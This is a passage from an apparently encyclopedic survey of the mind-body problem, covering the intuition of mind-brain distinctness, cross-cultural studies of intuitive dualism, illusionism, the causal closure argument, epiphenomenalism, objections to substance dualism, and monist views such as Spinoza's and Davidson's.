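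Sundström objects that Papineau's account predicts an intuition of distinctness in cases where nobody has one. Papineau allows that people can think about pain either while imagining it or without imagining it. Someone can therefore consider whether pain thought of in the first way is the same as pain thought of in the second way. One half of this thought comes with a touch of pain and the other doesn't, yet it seems obvious that both halves are about the same thing.

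In a second example, Sundström looks at the off-white background of a document on his screen and wonders whether his brother's most salient current experience is of the same kind as his own. He can think about his brother's experience without knowing what it is, so only one half of the thought involves an experience of off-white. He may well doubt that the experiences are the same, but he lacks the conviction people have about pain and neurons, that they *couldn't* be the same.

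Papineau replies that the two halves may be more alike than they appear. Sundström may secretly imagine off-white when he thinks about his brother, or he may think about his own experience without using it. The first suggestion is possible, but the second is hard to accept because Sundström is looking at the colour and attending to it as he thinks.

Kammerer (2018), in *Is the Antipathetic Fallacy Responsible for the Intuition that Consciousness is Distinct*, designed new cases to exclude it. He imagines sitting with his sister Elise in front of a television showing random coloured shapes. He closes his eyes and presses a button that changes the picture, so Elise can see the new shape but he can't know what it is. He thinks about her experience, then opens his eyes to complete the thought. The table gives this case and three variations, with his judgement about each.

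| What he thinks about first | What he identifies it with | Does only one half use the experience? | Do they seem distinct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| His own experience of a blue square, eyes open | The state of his brain when it detects that blue square, eyes open | No | Yes |
| Elise's current experience, eyes closed | An experience of a purple hexagon, eyes open | Yes | No |
| The current state of Elise's visual cortex, eyes closed | The state of her visual cortex when she looks at this red oval, eyes open | Yes | No |
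| Elise's current experience, eyes closed | The state of her visual cortex when she looks at this blue spiral, eyes open | Yes | Yes |

If these judgements are right, a contrast between the two halves is neither necessary nor sufficient for the intuition. Papineau can accept the first row, since he thinks the intuition has several causes. He could deal with the middle rows by restricting the fallacy to thoughts that identify something felt with something physical. The last row is harder for him to explain. The thought that uses an experience of a blue spiral is the one about Elise's cortex, so if the fallacy produced the intuition, her cortex should seem to have the extra ingredient. Instead, her experience seems irreducible to anything physical, though Kammerer is thinking about it with his eyes shut.

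One might object that judging an identity requires holding both halves in mind at once, so the shape Kammerer sees accompanies both when he makes his judgement. He answers that this would be true of pain and neurons too, which would leave no contrast for the antipathetic fallacy to depend on. The remaining weakness is that the judgements are all his own. They seem right, but it would be easy to put the cases to other people.

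### A dualist explanation

Robinson (2007), in *Papineau’s Conceptual Dualism and the Distinctness Intuition*, offers an explanation that doesn't attribute a fallacy to anyone. Neuroscience shows that the brain states involved in seeing red and seeing green differ in very complicated ways, such as in how often and when large numbers of neurons fire. But the difference between the two experiences seems simple to someone who looks at a strawberry and then at a leaf. Robinson, a dualist, thinks people find the experience and the brain state distinct because they notice this mismatch.

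A physicalist will say that one complex property can appear simple when people think about it phenomenally. Robinson replies that to appear a certain way is to appear to have some property. If a blue shirt looks green in bad light, we explain this by saying that it appears to have a different property, greenness. So a physicalist who appeals to appearances brings in a second property, when the aim was to use only one. Robinson sees no other physicalist explanation of the mismatch, but he admits he can't prove that there is none, and he doesn't regard the argument as a proof of dualism.

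Another explanation seems possible, because a thought can fail to represent something as complex without representing it as simple. Someone can recognise a friend's voice on the telephone without knowing how complicated the sound wave is. Robinson would answer that the sound of the voice, as heard, really is simple, and that this is the property he is talking about. But a physicalist who thinks introspection reveals only part of what an experience is has no reason to agree. The mismatch also probably doesn't explain why the intuition is so common, because people can have the intuition without knowing much about the brain.

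### Are people natural dualists?

The intuition might come from something more general than our concepts of experience. In *Descartes' Baby* (2004), the psychologist Paul Bloom argued that infants naturally become dualists because they have one mental system for understanding people and another for physical objects. Anything they encounter engages one system or the other, so minds and bodies come to seem different kinds of thing. This would explain why stories about people swapping bodies are so easy to follow.

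Papineau thinks the proposal explains too much, because the system for understanding people deals with beliefs as well as feelings. Someone can believe that Jack stole the tarts without thinking about it at the moment. This belief doesn't feel like anything, and Papineau finds no temptation to think it must be non-physical. If he is right, the intuition depends on how we think about feelings in particular.

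Psychologists have mostly studied natural dualism by asking which of a person's capacities continue after death. In the largest such study, Hoogeveen, Altay and colleagues, in *Does She Still Love and Feel Hungry?*, gave 10,195 adults in 24 countries a story about Bill, whose grandmother has just died. Depending on the version, a doctor tells Bill that she is dead, or a priest or other religious figure tells him that she is with God. Participants then answered yes or no to six questions about her. These are the percentages who thought that each capacity continued:

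| Capacity | Yes |
|---|---|
| Loves Bill | 59% |
| Knows his favourite food | 42% |
| Wants to talk to him | 42% |
| Can hear his voice | 33% |
| Has a functioning brain | 11% |
| Can be hungry | 5% |

The researchers counted the first three capacities as mental and the others as bodily. People in every country were more likely to say that the mental ones continued, with averages across the whole sample of 47.4% for mental capacities and 16.1% for bodily ones. Yet the most common response was no to all six questions, both overall and in each of the 24 countries except China, India, Japan, Romania and Singapore.

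Psychologists who think dualism comes naturally to people have been especially interested in those who deny an afterlife but still attribute thoughts to the dead. In a small study in 2002, more than half of such people judged that emotions or knowledge continue after death. In the 24-country sample, fewer than a quarter of those who rejected an afterlife said that any of the six capacities continued. More people, 19.4% of all participants, professed some belief in an afterlife but said that none of the capacities continued. The samples mixed students, personal contacts and online panels, so comparisons between countries are rough, but one would not expect this pattern if dualism were the default and disbelief only superficial.

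Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in *Intuitive dualism and afterlife beliefs*, which studied six populations, some of them non-Western. They too found that people were more willing to say that knowledge and desires continue after death than that bodily states do, but most answers were that everything stops. They think this fits an intuitive materialism better than an intuitive dualism.

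The developmental evidence is also mixed. In Madagascar, Rita Astuti and Paul Harris found that seven-year-olds consistently said that both bodily and mental processes end at death, while five-year-olds gave no systematic answers. In *Understanding mortality and the life of the ancestors*, they argue that children develop both a biological and a religious conception of death. But Chudek and colleagues (2014) found that Fijians with more Western education gave fewer dualist interpretations. They also found that the hypothesis that dualism emerges early and everywhere fitted their data much better than the hypothesis that people pick it up from Western culture.

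Answers also depend on how researchers ask. *Does the body survive death* reports that Americans thought psychological processes more likely than biological ones to continue after death, whether or not the story mentioned God. In Vanuatu, a country in the South Pacific, when the story mentioned God, people thought biological processes were the more likely to continue. This fits an objection to the idea of natural dualism by the philosopher Mitch Hodge. He points out that people around the world imagine the dead as having bodies (*Are humans intuitive dualists?*).

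The psychologist Iris Berent uses a second task to avoid religious ideas about death. She asks people to imagine an exact replica of someone's body and say which of the person's traits it would have. People consider traits such as knowledge among the least likely to appear in the replica, but among the most likely to survive the loss of the body. We would expect this if they thought of knowledge as separate from the body. In *The “Hard Problem of Consciousness” Arises from Human Psychology*, Berent argues that this bias is why consciousness seems so hard to explain. The bias varies between people. In *The illusion of the mind–body divide is attenuated in males*, men were more likely than women to say the replica would have the original person's knowledge, and less likely to say that psychological traits continue after death.

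The replica task is better evidence for natural dualism than the story about Bill's grandmother, but neither quite measures what Papineau describes. Hunger has a distinctive feeling, and almost everybody thinks it ends with the body. Knowing someone's favourite food need not feel like anything, and people are far more willing to say that it continues. If ordinary dualism is mainly about knowledge and love, it doesn't explain why philosophers find it so hard to believe that a pain is a neural firing. To test for that difficulty, psychologists would have to give people good evidence that feelings are brain states, then ask whether they believe it.

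### Illusionism and the meta-problem

Papineau believes that pains feel as they do and that this feeling is physical. He thinks people go wrong only in concluding that the feeling is distinct from anything physical. Illusionists think introspection itself is mistaken, because it represents people as having phenomenal properties that nobody has. Kammerer, an illusionist, says that people represent themselves as conscious "even though consciousness does not really exist", where being conscious means having phenomenal properties. On this view, people still see, remember and try to get away from what hurts them.

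Illusionists don't have to find a physical state that is identical with the feel of pain. They only have to explain why people are so sure that pain has a feel. But it is difficult to treat pain as an illusion. When a stick half in water looks bent, we can compare how it looks with how it is. If someone seems to themselves to be in agony, however, it is hard to see what they could be wrong about, since, as Kripke said, whatever feels like pain is pain. Illusionists answer that the seeming is itself only a representation, more like a judgement than a feeling. This is consistent, but anyone who can't believe that their agony is a neural firing will surely find it harder to believe that it doesn't feel like anything. Kammerer accepts that illusionism has problems of its own, which may not be easy to solve.

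The "meta-problem", as Chalmers calls it, is to explain why people judge that consciousness is so hard to explain. People express these judgements in speech and writing, so in principle scientists could explain them as they explain other behaviour, by tracing their causes in the brain. The explanation need not mention feelings. Illusionists hope that once we have this explanation, there will be nothing left to explain. Chalmers thinks we would still have to explain experience itself, but he regards the meta-problem as a good test of any theory of consciousness.

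In a reply to Chalmers, Papineau notes that Chalmers has always had his own explanation of why mind and brain seem distinct, which is that we can't derive feelings from physics. Papineau would again say that the case of Cary Grant and Archie Leach shows this explanation is insufficient. He lists other possible explanations, including the antipathetic fallacy, natural dualism, religious upbringing, and the thought that nothing in the brain is green or round when someone sees a green circle. He thinks several of them probably work together.

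Andrew Melnyk has suggested another explanation. When people learn that two things are the same, they normally merge their mental files on them, but the brain may store phenomenal and physical concepts too far apart for their files to be merged. Papineau worries that people would then find it equally hard to believe that redness is a way of reflecting light. Melnyk thinks they do, but that they attribute the difficulty to the experience of red rather than the colour of the object.

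### When does explaining a belief undermine it?

An optician can explain why someone believes there is a tree in front of them without giving them a reason to doubt that belief, because the explanation includes the tree. Explaining a belief undermines it when the same causes would have produced the belief even if it were false. For example, people would feel that the ground beneath them is still whether or not the earth was moving.

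Papineau argues that the intuition of distinctness is like the feeling that the ground is still. People's belief in dualism is evidence for it only if they would be less likely to believe it in a purely physical world. But most present-day dualists accept causal closure, the thesis that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. If they are right, non-physical feelings make no difference to what anyone says or writes, and people would have professed dualism without them.

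Robinson says that people find experience and brain distinct because experienced differences are simple. But he also thinks that experiences have no physical effects, so their simplicity can't be what leads anyone to say that experience and brain are distinct. A dualist who rejects causal closure avoids this problem, because feelings could then influence what people say about them.

Papineau's argument is also limited to the intuition as people publicly express it, as he acknowledges in a footnote. A dualist may say that their evidence is what they are aware of when they attend to a pain, not the fact that many people believe in dualism. Chalmers gave an answer of this sort when he said that our certainty about consciousness comes from having experiences. Someone who accepts that answer can agree with Papineau's whole causal story and still deny that it affects their reasons.

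Polcyn (2010), in *The Conceivability Argument and the Intuition of Dualism*, extends Papineau's idea into an argument against the conceivability principle. If zombies seem possible only because people can't shake off the belief that feelings and brain states are distinct, and that belief could easily be false, then zombies' seeming possible is a poor guide to whether they are. This is a good reason not to trust one's first reaction to zombies. But Chalmers's argument begins from the claim that ideal reasoning could not rule zombies out, which most a posteriori physicalists accept for reasons to do with phenomenal concepts. Someone without the dualist intuition could still accept that claim, and would still need a reason to reject the principle.

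Philosophers disagree about whether anyone could lose the intuition that mind and brain are distinct. Richard Rorty thought that people who grew up in a materialist culture would see nothing puzzling about mind and brain. David Papineau suspects that the intuition comes from the way human minds work, and that physicalists will have to live with it, as astronomers live with the feeling that the ground is still.

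## The case against dualism and the replies to it

Physicalists who treat the intuition of distinctness as an error need a reason to think that mind and brain are not distinct. Correlations between the two aren't enough, because a law of nature connecting two distinct things would produce the same correlations. Physicalists most often appeal to the physical effects of experiences. People take aspirin because their heads hurt, and it is hard to see how the pain could move anyone's arm unless it was something in the brain.

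### The causal argument

Gertler gives the argument in a version that she adapts from Papineau:

1. Some conscious experiences have physical effects.
2. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause.
3. The physical effects of experiences do not always have two distinct sufficient causes.
4. So the experiences that have physical effects are part of the physical causes of those effects.

Suppose Nadia's pain makes her reach for an aspirin. Her arm moves because muscle fibres contract, and they contract because of nerve signals from her motor cortex. If every step has a sufficient physical cause and the pain is not physical, then the pain either contributes nothing to the movement or is a redundant cause of it. If the pain is one of the neural events in the chain, neither problem arises.

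The second premise is causal closure, the claim that every physical effect has an immediate, sufficient physical cause. Papineau (2005), in *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain*, explains that the cause has to be sufficient because a cause that worked only with the help of a soul would leave physics incomplete. It also has to be immediate, so that the effect doesn't depend on anything non-physical in between. Closure doesn't imply that everything is physical, since it could be true in a world with ghosts that never moved anything. Most subjects are not closed in this way. For example, the extinction of the dinosaurs was a biological event, but one of its causes was a meteorite, which is not biological.

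Some quantum events have no sufficient cause, so a more careful version of closure is that prior physical events fix the chances of every physical effect. This still excludes an independent mind, because a mind that influenced whether a random event in the brain occurred would presumably alter chances that prior physical events had already fixed.

The word "physical" is as hard to define here as in the definition of physicalism. Papineau suggests that it can mean "neither essentially mental nor biological". On this reading, closure means that every change in matter has causes one could identify without mental or biological terms, and that claim is enough for the argument.

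The conclusion may be stronger than physicalists want. Creatures with very different brains might all feel pain, so most physicalists say that brain states necessitate pain rather than being identical with it. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim objected that the pain is then still a second cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007) describes the usual reply, that two causes are harmless if one is nothing over and above the other. Dualists can't give this reply, because they hold that the brain state could have occurred without the pain.

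### Why scientists came to accept closure

Papineau argues that closure is a recent scientific discovery. Descartes believed that nature conserves the total "amount of motion", meaning mass multiplied by speed. A mind could therefore change the direction of particles in the brain without breaking any law, as long as it didn't change their speed. Leibniz saw that this physics was wrong. In his own physics, nature conserves kinetic energy and momentum, which has a direction, and every change of motion comes from a collision, so minds cannot affect how bodies move. Leibniz concluded that minds never act on bodies and that God has arranged for the two to correspond, not that the mind is the brain.

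Newton's physics again allowed minds to affect matter, because it included forces that act without collision, such as gravity, and set no limit on how many kinds there were. Newton's followers accepted magnetic and chemical forces, vital forces in living things, and mental forces in sentient ones. By the middle of the nineteenth century, physicists had concluded that all forces conserve the sum of kinetic and potential energy. Mental forces could meet this requirement by storing any energy they took, but they would have to follow strict laws and could not arise spontaneously.

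On Papineau's account, scientists turned against mental forces mainly because of physiology. During the twentieth century they learned in detail how nerve cells work and found nothing that ordinary physical and chemical forces could not explain. The familiar arguments for physicalism date from the 1950s and 1960s, after causal closure had won wide acceptance. Papineau takes this timing as a sign that physicalism followed the science and was not just a fashion. *Papineau on the Rise of Physicalism*, a blog post, praises his account but calls the history quick and occasionally speculative.

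In *Physical Determinability*, Gibb questions how much the conservation laws support closure. Even if there is no mental energy, closure follows from those laws only with two further assumptions. The first is that nothing can redistribute energy without supplying some. C. D. Broad appears to have denied this when he suggested that mental events prompt transfers of energy between physical events without transferring any themselves. The second is that a non-physical thing could help determine what happens in a physical system only by changing the amount or distribution of its energy or momentum.

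E. J. Lowe and Gibb both deny the latter assumption. Lowe thought that if we traced the causes of an arm movement backwards, we would find a branching tree of separate neural events, and it would look like a coincidence that they all led to that movement. In his view, the mental event explains why they converge, without acting on any one of them. According to Gibb, a mental event is a "double preventer", which stops something that would have stopped the movement. Similarly, someone who holds back a guard dog helps a visitor reach the door without pushing the visitor.

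These proposals show that the conservation laws don't rule out a role for the mind, but they are less effective against the evidence from physiology. If each event in Lowe's tree has a sufficient physical cause, the earliest events together seem to be enough to cause the movement, whether or not it looks like a coincidence. And if non-physical events held back neural processes, we would expect to find processes in the brain that failed to occur even though all their physical conditions were present. Physiologists haven't found any. But they haven't traced every cause of a voluntary movement either, and Papineau himself says that people who study neurons assume the causes are electromagnetic and chemical. So the main evidence for closure is that this assumption has worked very well for a long time, which is good evidence but weaker than a direct test.

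### Could experiences have no effects?

Many present-day dualists accept closure and reject the first premise. Epiphenomenalism is the view that brain events cause experiences but experiences have no physical effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999) reports that T. H. Huxley compared mental events to a steam whistle that adds nothing to the work of a locomotive.

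The obvious objection to epiphenomenalism is that it implies pain doesn't make anyone wince. Epiphenomenalists answer that people can be wrong about what causes what. A falling barometer regularly comes before a storm but doesn't cause it, and a neural firing might similarly cause both the pain and the wince. When someone touches a hot stove, for example, the hand moves before the pain begins.

Evolution presents a harder problem for the view that experience has no effects. Natural selection can't favour something that doesn't affect behaviour, but experience could be a by-product of neural processes that selection did favour. William James pointed out that this doesn't explain why what is good for us usually feels good. If feelings had no effects, eating could have been painful and burns pleasant, and everyone would have behaved in the same way.

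Epiphenomenalists reply that the brain's reward system makes animals repeat or avoid what they have just done, and that evolution would have matched this system to what is useful. They add that "pleasure" refers to whatever conscious effect is produced by the events in this system that encourage repetition. This explains why useful activities come with something that qualifies as "pleasure", but not why it feels good, which is what James wanted to know. If the laws had attached the feeling of agony to those same events, the agony would count as pleasure by this definition, which is hard to accept if whatever feels like pain is pain.

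Epiphenomenalism also seems to undercut belief in itself. If pain doesn't cause Nadia to say "I am in pain", it seems she would say so whether or not she was in pain. The same would be true of anything epiphenomenalists say in defence of their view.

William Robinson replies that, under the actual laws, Nadia would not have spoken unless she had been in pain, because the neural event that led to her words also produced the pain. He thinks this dependence makes her report informative, and that it would hold equally if the pain had caused the report. Chalmers replies instead that people are directly acquainted with their experiences, and that this acquaintance justifies their beliefs without having to cause them.

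Michael Pauen asks how epiphenomenalists know that any laws connect brains with feelings. They accept that a world could have our physics without such laws. Even if we each know what we are feeling now, our memories of past feelings would be the same in a world where those feelings had never occurred. Robinson's reply takes the laws for granted, and acquaintance with a present pain doesn't reveal what we felt yesterday. An epiphenomenalist could say that stable laws are the simplest hypothesis, but that assumes simplicity is a guide to truth, which dualists have reason to doubt. The objection shows that epiphenomenalists have trouble justifying ordinary beliefs about their own past, though not that belief in epiphenomenalism refutes itself.

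Epiphenomenalists can more easily explain how we know about other people's minds. If pain causes nothing, we can't infer from a wince that pain caused it. But other people's bodies are much like our own, so we can infer that similar injuries hurt them too. Inferring similar effects from similar causes is at least as safe as inferring similar causes from similar effects.

### Two causes, or a gap in physics

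Dualists who think the pain helps move Nadia's arm can keep closure and deny the third premise. On this view, the movement has two sufficient causes, the neural firing and the pain, and philosophers call it overdetermined. Overdetermination can happen by chance, as when a bullet and a bolt of lightning strike a man at the same moment and either alone would have killed him.

Papineau objects that, for the dualist, an action would have two such causes whenever anyone acted on a feeling, and that some mechanism would have to keep them together. This is less serious than it sounds, because the dualist already believes in a law by which the firing is always accompanied by the pain. The bigger problem is that the pain makes no difference, since Nadia's arm would have moved anyway given the firing. Most people wanted to preserve the thought that it moved because she was in pain.

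Denying closure would preserve that thought. Descartes denied it for human actions, and a few philosophers still do. This commits them to holding that what happens somewhere in the brain depends on something besides physical conditions. Interactionists can say that nobody has examined the brain closely enough to rule this out, but as physiologists explain more, fewer places remain where it could happen.

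Gertler suggests a subtler way to resist the argument from closure. If "physical" means whatever structure and dynamics can fully describe, then it is nearly trivial that physical effects have physical explanations. But the argument also assumes that an arm movement is nothing more than its structure and dynamics. If the movement has some further aspect, an experience might be needed to explain that aspect, and no experiment could show that physics describes everything about matter.

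This is right about what experiments can show, but it doesn't help the dualist much. Nadia wanted her pain to explain why her hand moved towards the aspirin, which is a fact about where things are at different times. On Gertler's suggestion, physics would still fully explain that fact, and the pain would explain only something hidden in the movement.

### Does simplicity favour physicalism?

The causal argument relies partly on simplicity. Lycan (2009), in *Giving Dualism its Due*, points out that Papineau appeals to simplicity to reject epiphenomenalism. Papineau says that if materialism and epiphenomenalism both fit the evidence, we should prefer the view that doesn't treat conscious states as products of the brain with no effects of their own. Lycan thinks the case against overdetermination also rests on simplicity, because no observation counts against overdetermination.

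He finds a similar weakness in the argument of Lewis and Armstrong, who defined pain by its causal role and claimed that neuroscientists have found the state that plays this role. A dualist will say that pain is primarily what feels like pain, and that people had to learn what causes it. A dualist can also say that two states play the role, one neural and one non-neural.

In *Sensations and Brain Processes*, Smart (1959) appealed directly to Occam's razor, the principle that one shouldn't assume more things than one needs. Science was increasingly describing organisms as physical mechanisms, and sensations seemed to be the only exception. Saying that sensations are correlated with brain processes doesn't remove the exception, because "You cannot correlate something with itself." In Smart's example, one can correlate footprints with a burglar, but not a burglar with himself. The dualist would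 also need strange laws connecting a sensation with an arrangement of perhaps billions of neurons, whereas Smart expected the ultimate laws of nature to concern simple things such as particles.

Lycan agrees that simplicity is a reason to prefer a theory, but only when nearly everything else is equal. Dualists think they have found many differences between feelings and neural events, and simplicity can't decide the matter until someone shows that these differences are only apparent. Lycan also denies that types of mental state correlate with types of neural event. For example, people who believe that a Frenchman has been assassinated in Trafalgar Square surely have no type of neural event in common.

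The example is unfair to Smart, who applied his theory to sensations and not to beliefs, as Lycan acknowledges in a note. Correlations between a sensation and a type of brain event are more plausible, at least within one species. A correlation would need an explanation even if it ran in only one direction, so that a certain neural firing always came with pain but pain sometimes came without that firing.

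Gertler writes that physicalism might be simpler than dualism in two ways, by needing fewer basic kinds of thing and by needing fewer basic laws. She suspects this apparent simplicity is why people feel dualists bear a special burden of proof. But the Mary and zombie arguments are supposed to show that physicalism leaves out some of the data, and it would be wrong to dismiss those data because including them complicates a theory.

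She also asks why a simpler theory should be more likely to be true. Michael Huemer has argued that it is circular to answer by pointing to the success of science, which prefers simple theories, because success in prediction is a reason to think a theory true only if its truth is the simplest explanation of that success. Elliott Sober thinks simplicity may help scientists make accurate predictions, but he knows of no way to connect the parsimony argument for mind–brain identity with truth.

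Dualists should be careful with this reply. The chemists who identified salt with NaCl could have supposed instead that salt and NaCl were two substances that always occurred together, but that would have been perverse. A dualist can say that salt is different because an ideal reasoner could have derived the identity. But it was reasonable for the chemists to identify the two without knowing that, so simplicity must have some weight even where nobody can explain why.

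Simplicity therefore seems to favor physicalism but not to answer the arguments for dualism. If phenomenal concepts explain why zombies are conceivable, the two views fit the data about equally well, and physicalism is the better choice because it is simpler. Otherwise, Gertler is right that simplicity hardly matters.

### Nine objections to the soul

Most textbook objections to dualism are objections to souls. Lycan, a materialist who doesn't expect to change his mind, collects nine of them and answers each on behalf of substance dualism. He chose that view because it claims more than property dualism, so property dualism must be at least as easy to defend. The table shows which objections are also problems for property dualism.

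| Objection to souls | Does it also affect property dualism? |
|---|---|
| Nobody can see how an immaterial mind could move matter | Partly. Experiences have a place in the brain, but their influence would still need explaining. |
| Souls are obscure and explain no public fact | Yes, if one counts only public facts as evidence |
| Interaction breaks the laws of physics | Only if experiences change what happens in the brain |
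| Natural selection could not have produced souls | Yes, mainly in James's version |
| Dualism explains little compared with neuroscience | Yes |
| Everything mental depends closely on the brain | No. Property dualists expect this. |
| Nobody could know another person's mind | Yes, mainly for epiphenomenalists |
| Nothing explains why a thought belongs to one soul and not another | Not in this form, since there are no souls |
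| Nothing pairs a soul with one particular body | No. The experience belongs to the person or brain that has it. |

Lycan thinks the problem of interaction is by far the most damaging objection to dualism. Descartes compared the mind's influence on the body to gravity, Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia rejected the comparison, and nobody has produced a much better model since. Lycan replies that philosophers have no good theory of causation in general. On one popular theory, a cause is roughly something without which the effect would not have happened, and that theory allows a movement to depend on an immaterial decision. He adds that physics already contains very odd phenomena, so a model might yet emerge.

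He also proposes that dualists stop saying minds are outside space. A mind could be where it seems to be, in the head behind the eyes. Two physical things can't occupy the same place at once, but a mind could share a place with the brain because it isn't physical. It has no mass or charge and isn't made of particles. Newton already thought that created minds have a location.

The point about causation answers the claim that interaction is inconceivable, since we learn what causes what by observation, often long before we know how the cause works. But it doesn't answer the causal argument, which claims only that physical causes already account for the movements of matter, not that minds couldn't move it. The appeal to the oddness of physics is much weaker, because it gives us no reason to expect a model of this kind.

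Lycan defers on the conservation laws to E. Averill and B. Keating, who distinguish weaker versions from stronger ones. Physics uses only the weaker versions, and these are consistent with interaction. For example, a weaker law might be that energy stays constant in any system on which nothing acts from outside. If a soul acts on a brain, the brain isn't such a system, so the law doesn't apply to it. This answers the charge that interaction contradicts physics, but an interactionist still has to explain why physiologists never find energy or momentum changing in the brain without a physical cause, or deny, as Broad and Gibb do, that a mind would have to change the brain's energy or momentum to affect it.

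Paul Churchland thought that the mind's dependence on the brain comes close to refuting substance dualism. He argued that if reasoning, emotion and consciousness took place in a soul that used the brain only to receive sensations and send out commands, drugs and brain injuries would have little effect on them, but the effects are large. Lycan answers that no dualist ever thought the soul needed the brain for so little. The signals that reach the senses contain much less information than the resulting experiences, so the soul may need a brain to do an enormous amount of processing. Most people also need a calculator for complicated arithmetic but are distinct from it, and the soul may depend on the brain in the same way.

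This explains why brain damage affects sight or arithmetic, but it explains the effect of general anaesthetics less well. Someone who has lost their calculator and can't see or hear is still awake, whereas an anaesthetic takes away consciousness. A dualist can add that souls need working brains to be conscious at all. That is consistent with the evidence, but nobody would have predicted it from the theory, and it leaves very little that the soul can do by itself. Lycan shows only that the objection isn't decisive. He admits that the picture is implausible, though he attributes this to the implausibility of dualism itself.

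The pairing problem comes from John Foster and Kim. The University of Notre Dame's *Arguments against dualism* compares it to working out which of two gunshots killed someone, which we can do by following a continuous path through space from the gun to the victim. If minds are not in space, there is no path from a desire to a hand, so it is unclear why a person's desire raises their own hand and not someone else's. The contents of the minds can't explain this, because two people could in principle have exactly similar minds and brains.

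Lycan thinks that locating minds in heads solves the problem, because each mind then has a different location. He also answers that some causal connections may have no explanation, and that, according to Karen Bennett, comparable cases arise among purely physical things.

Shiller's *Interactionism for the Discerning Mind?* makes the problem harder. He argues that each unexplained causal difference makes a theory less plausible, though he doesn't insist that every one must have an explanation. Interactionists need at least one unexplained difference for every mind. He also points out that a mind has to affect the right neurons as well as the right brain. To pick up a cup of tea, it would have to excite a complicated pattern of neurons spread among billions of others. Neurons that control the hands don't differ systematically in themselves from those that control the feet, and their functions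 differ mainly because of their connections, so it is hard to say how a mind could tell them apart.

Lycan's proposal works for the problem as Kim stated it, but a mind behind the eyes is close to a great many neurons, and its location doesn't explain how it selects a few of them. A dualist could give the mind a detailed spatial structure to match the brain's, but the mind would then resemble a second brain more than a soul.

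Lycan answers the other five objections more briefly. To the objection that souls are obscure theoretical posits, he replies that people know their own minds from the inside. This is a fair reply to someone who counts only public facts, but people know from the inside only that they have experiences, not that a soul has them. Evolution is no special problem if soul and body can interact, because a soul that affects behaviour could help an animal survive. On the objection that dualism explains little, dualism should be compared with materialism, which also explains little by itself, rather than with neuroscience, which is a science and not a rival philosophical theory.

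Lycan replies that if minds cause behaviour, one can infer other people's minds from what they do, much as most materialists would. He also holds that a thought belongs to one soul and not another because that soul is connected with a particular body. He says that whatever explains how minds evolved must also explain this connection. This is the weakest of his answers, because nobody knows what that explanation would be.

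Property dualists don't need most of these answers. On their view, Nadia's pain is a property of Nadia or her brain, so nothing has to pair it with her body, and they expect it to stop when the anaesthetist stops the relevant neural activity. But they still have to explain what her pain contributes when she reaches for the aspirin. Russellian monists hope to explain this by placing consciousness, or something that gives rise to it, in the matter whose behaviour physics describes.

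## Views that keep two descriptions without two separate realities

Dualists have trouble explaining what a pain contributes to a movement, and physicalists have trouble with why a neural firing should hurt. Some philosophers hope to avoid both problems by keeping the mental and physical descriptions of pain while denying that they describe separate realities. The table lists eight such views, which differ over what there is one of and what there are two of.

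| View | What is single | What is double | How the two are related |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-aspect monism | The substance of the world | Its attributes, thought and extension | Each event under one attribute is the same event under the other |
| Reflexive monism | The process going on in a person | The person's perspective and an observer's | Each gives part of the truth about the process |
| Anomalous monism | Events | Mental and physical vocabulary | One event can have both descriptions, but no strict laws connect them |
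| Epistemic dualism | Nature, including people | The perspectives of participant and observer | Neither reduces to the other |
| The missing-concept view | A state nobody can yet conceive of | Its felt and its physical features | Necessity, which the missing concept would let us see |
| Russellian monism | Matter | What it does and what it is in itself | Its inner nature is what does the things physics describes |
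| Subjective physicalism | Physical properties | Aspects of one property | Neither aspect can exist without the other |
| The equivalence thesis | The world | Conceptual schemes | Physicalism is true in one scheme and dualism in the other |

### One thing with two aspects

Baruch Spinoza, who wrote a generation after Descartes, held that there is only one substance, which he called God or Nature, and that people know it through two of its attributes, thought and extension. In the *Ethics* (1677), he says that a circle in nature and the idea of that circle are one thing expressed through different attributes, as are a human body and its mind. Spinoza explains bodily events only by other bodily events, and ideas only by other ideas. On his account, Nadia's arm moves because of signals in her nerves, and she decides to take an aspirin because of her pain. Nothing has to pass between her mind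 and body, because the bodily and mental events are one series under two attributes.

Spinoza's view solves the problem of interaction, but it commits him to saying that every body, however simple, has something like a mind. It also doesn't close the explanatory gap. If nobody can understand a feeling through its physical counterpart, nobody can see why something with one attribute should have the other. A property dualist can agree that a single person has both physical and felt features. The dispute is about whether one kind of feature could have existed without the other, and calling them aspects doesn't settle it.

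The psychologist Max Velmans developed reflexive monism, a modern dual-aspect view. He points out that dualists and physicalists both look for experiences inside the head, whereas someone who pricks a finger feels the pain in the finger. In his view, that person and a scientist watching their brain each have partial information about one process. He compares this to physicists' need to describe light both as waves and as particles. But quantum theory uses a single mathematical account to predict when light will behave in each way, and nobody has a comparable theory relating pain to neural firing.

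### One event in two vocabularies

In "Mental Events" (1970), Donald Davidson argued that mental events are physical precisely because no strict laws connect mental and physical descriptions. The argument has five steps:

1. Some mental events cause physical events, as when a decision makes an arm move.
2. When one event causes another, a strict law covers them, meaning a law without exceptions.
3. No strict laws apply to events described in mental terms. Strict laws belong to physics.
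4. So a mental event that causes a physical event must also have a physical description, under which the law applies to it.
5. Any event with a physical description is a physical event, so these mental events are physical.

The argument depends on the difference between an event and its descriptions. Davidson elsewhere imagines a hurricane, reported on a page of one newspaper, causing a catastrophe reported on a page of another. The event reported on the first page caused the event reported on the second, but no law connects events described by the pages they appear on, so one has to describe them differently to find the law.

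Davidson supports the third step by appealing to how people interpret each other. We decide what someone believes and wants by trying to make sense of them as a whole person who is mostly rational, and we revise our view of one belief in light of others. Physics has no such standard of rationality, so Davidson thought that no strict laws could connect mental and physical descriptions of people.

This may be right about beliefs and decisions, but it is less convincing for pain, since having a headache does not depend on having good reasons for it. Davidson's conclusion is also about events, not properties. Even if Nadia's pain is a neural event, its painfulness might be a further property of that event. *Ontological Novelty, Emergence, and the Mind-Body Problem* (Balog 2005) therefore treats Davidson's view as weaker than the physicalism that dualists usually attack. Jaegwon Kim added that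 if strict laws involve only physical properties, mental properties seem to have no effects. Davidson answered that events are causes however one describes them, but people usually suppose that the painfulness of a pain helps cause them to take aspirin.

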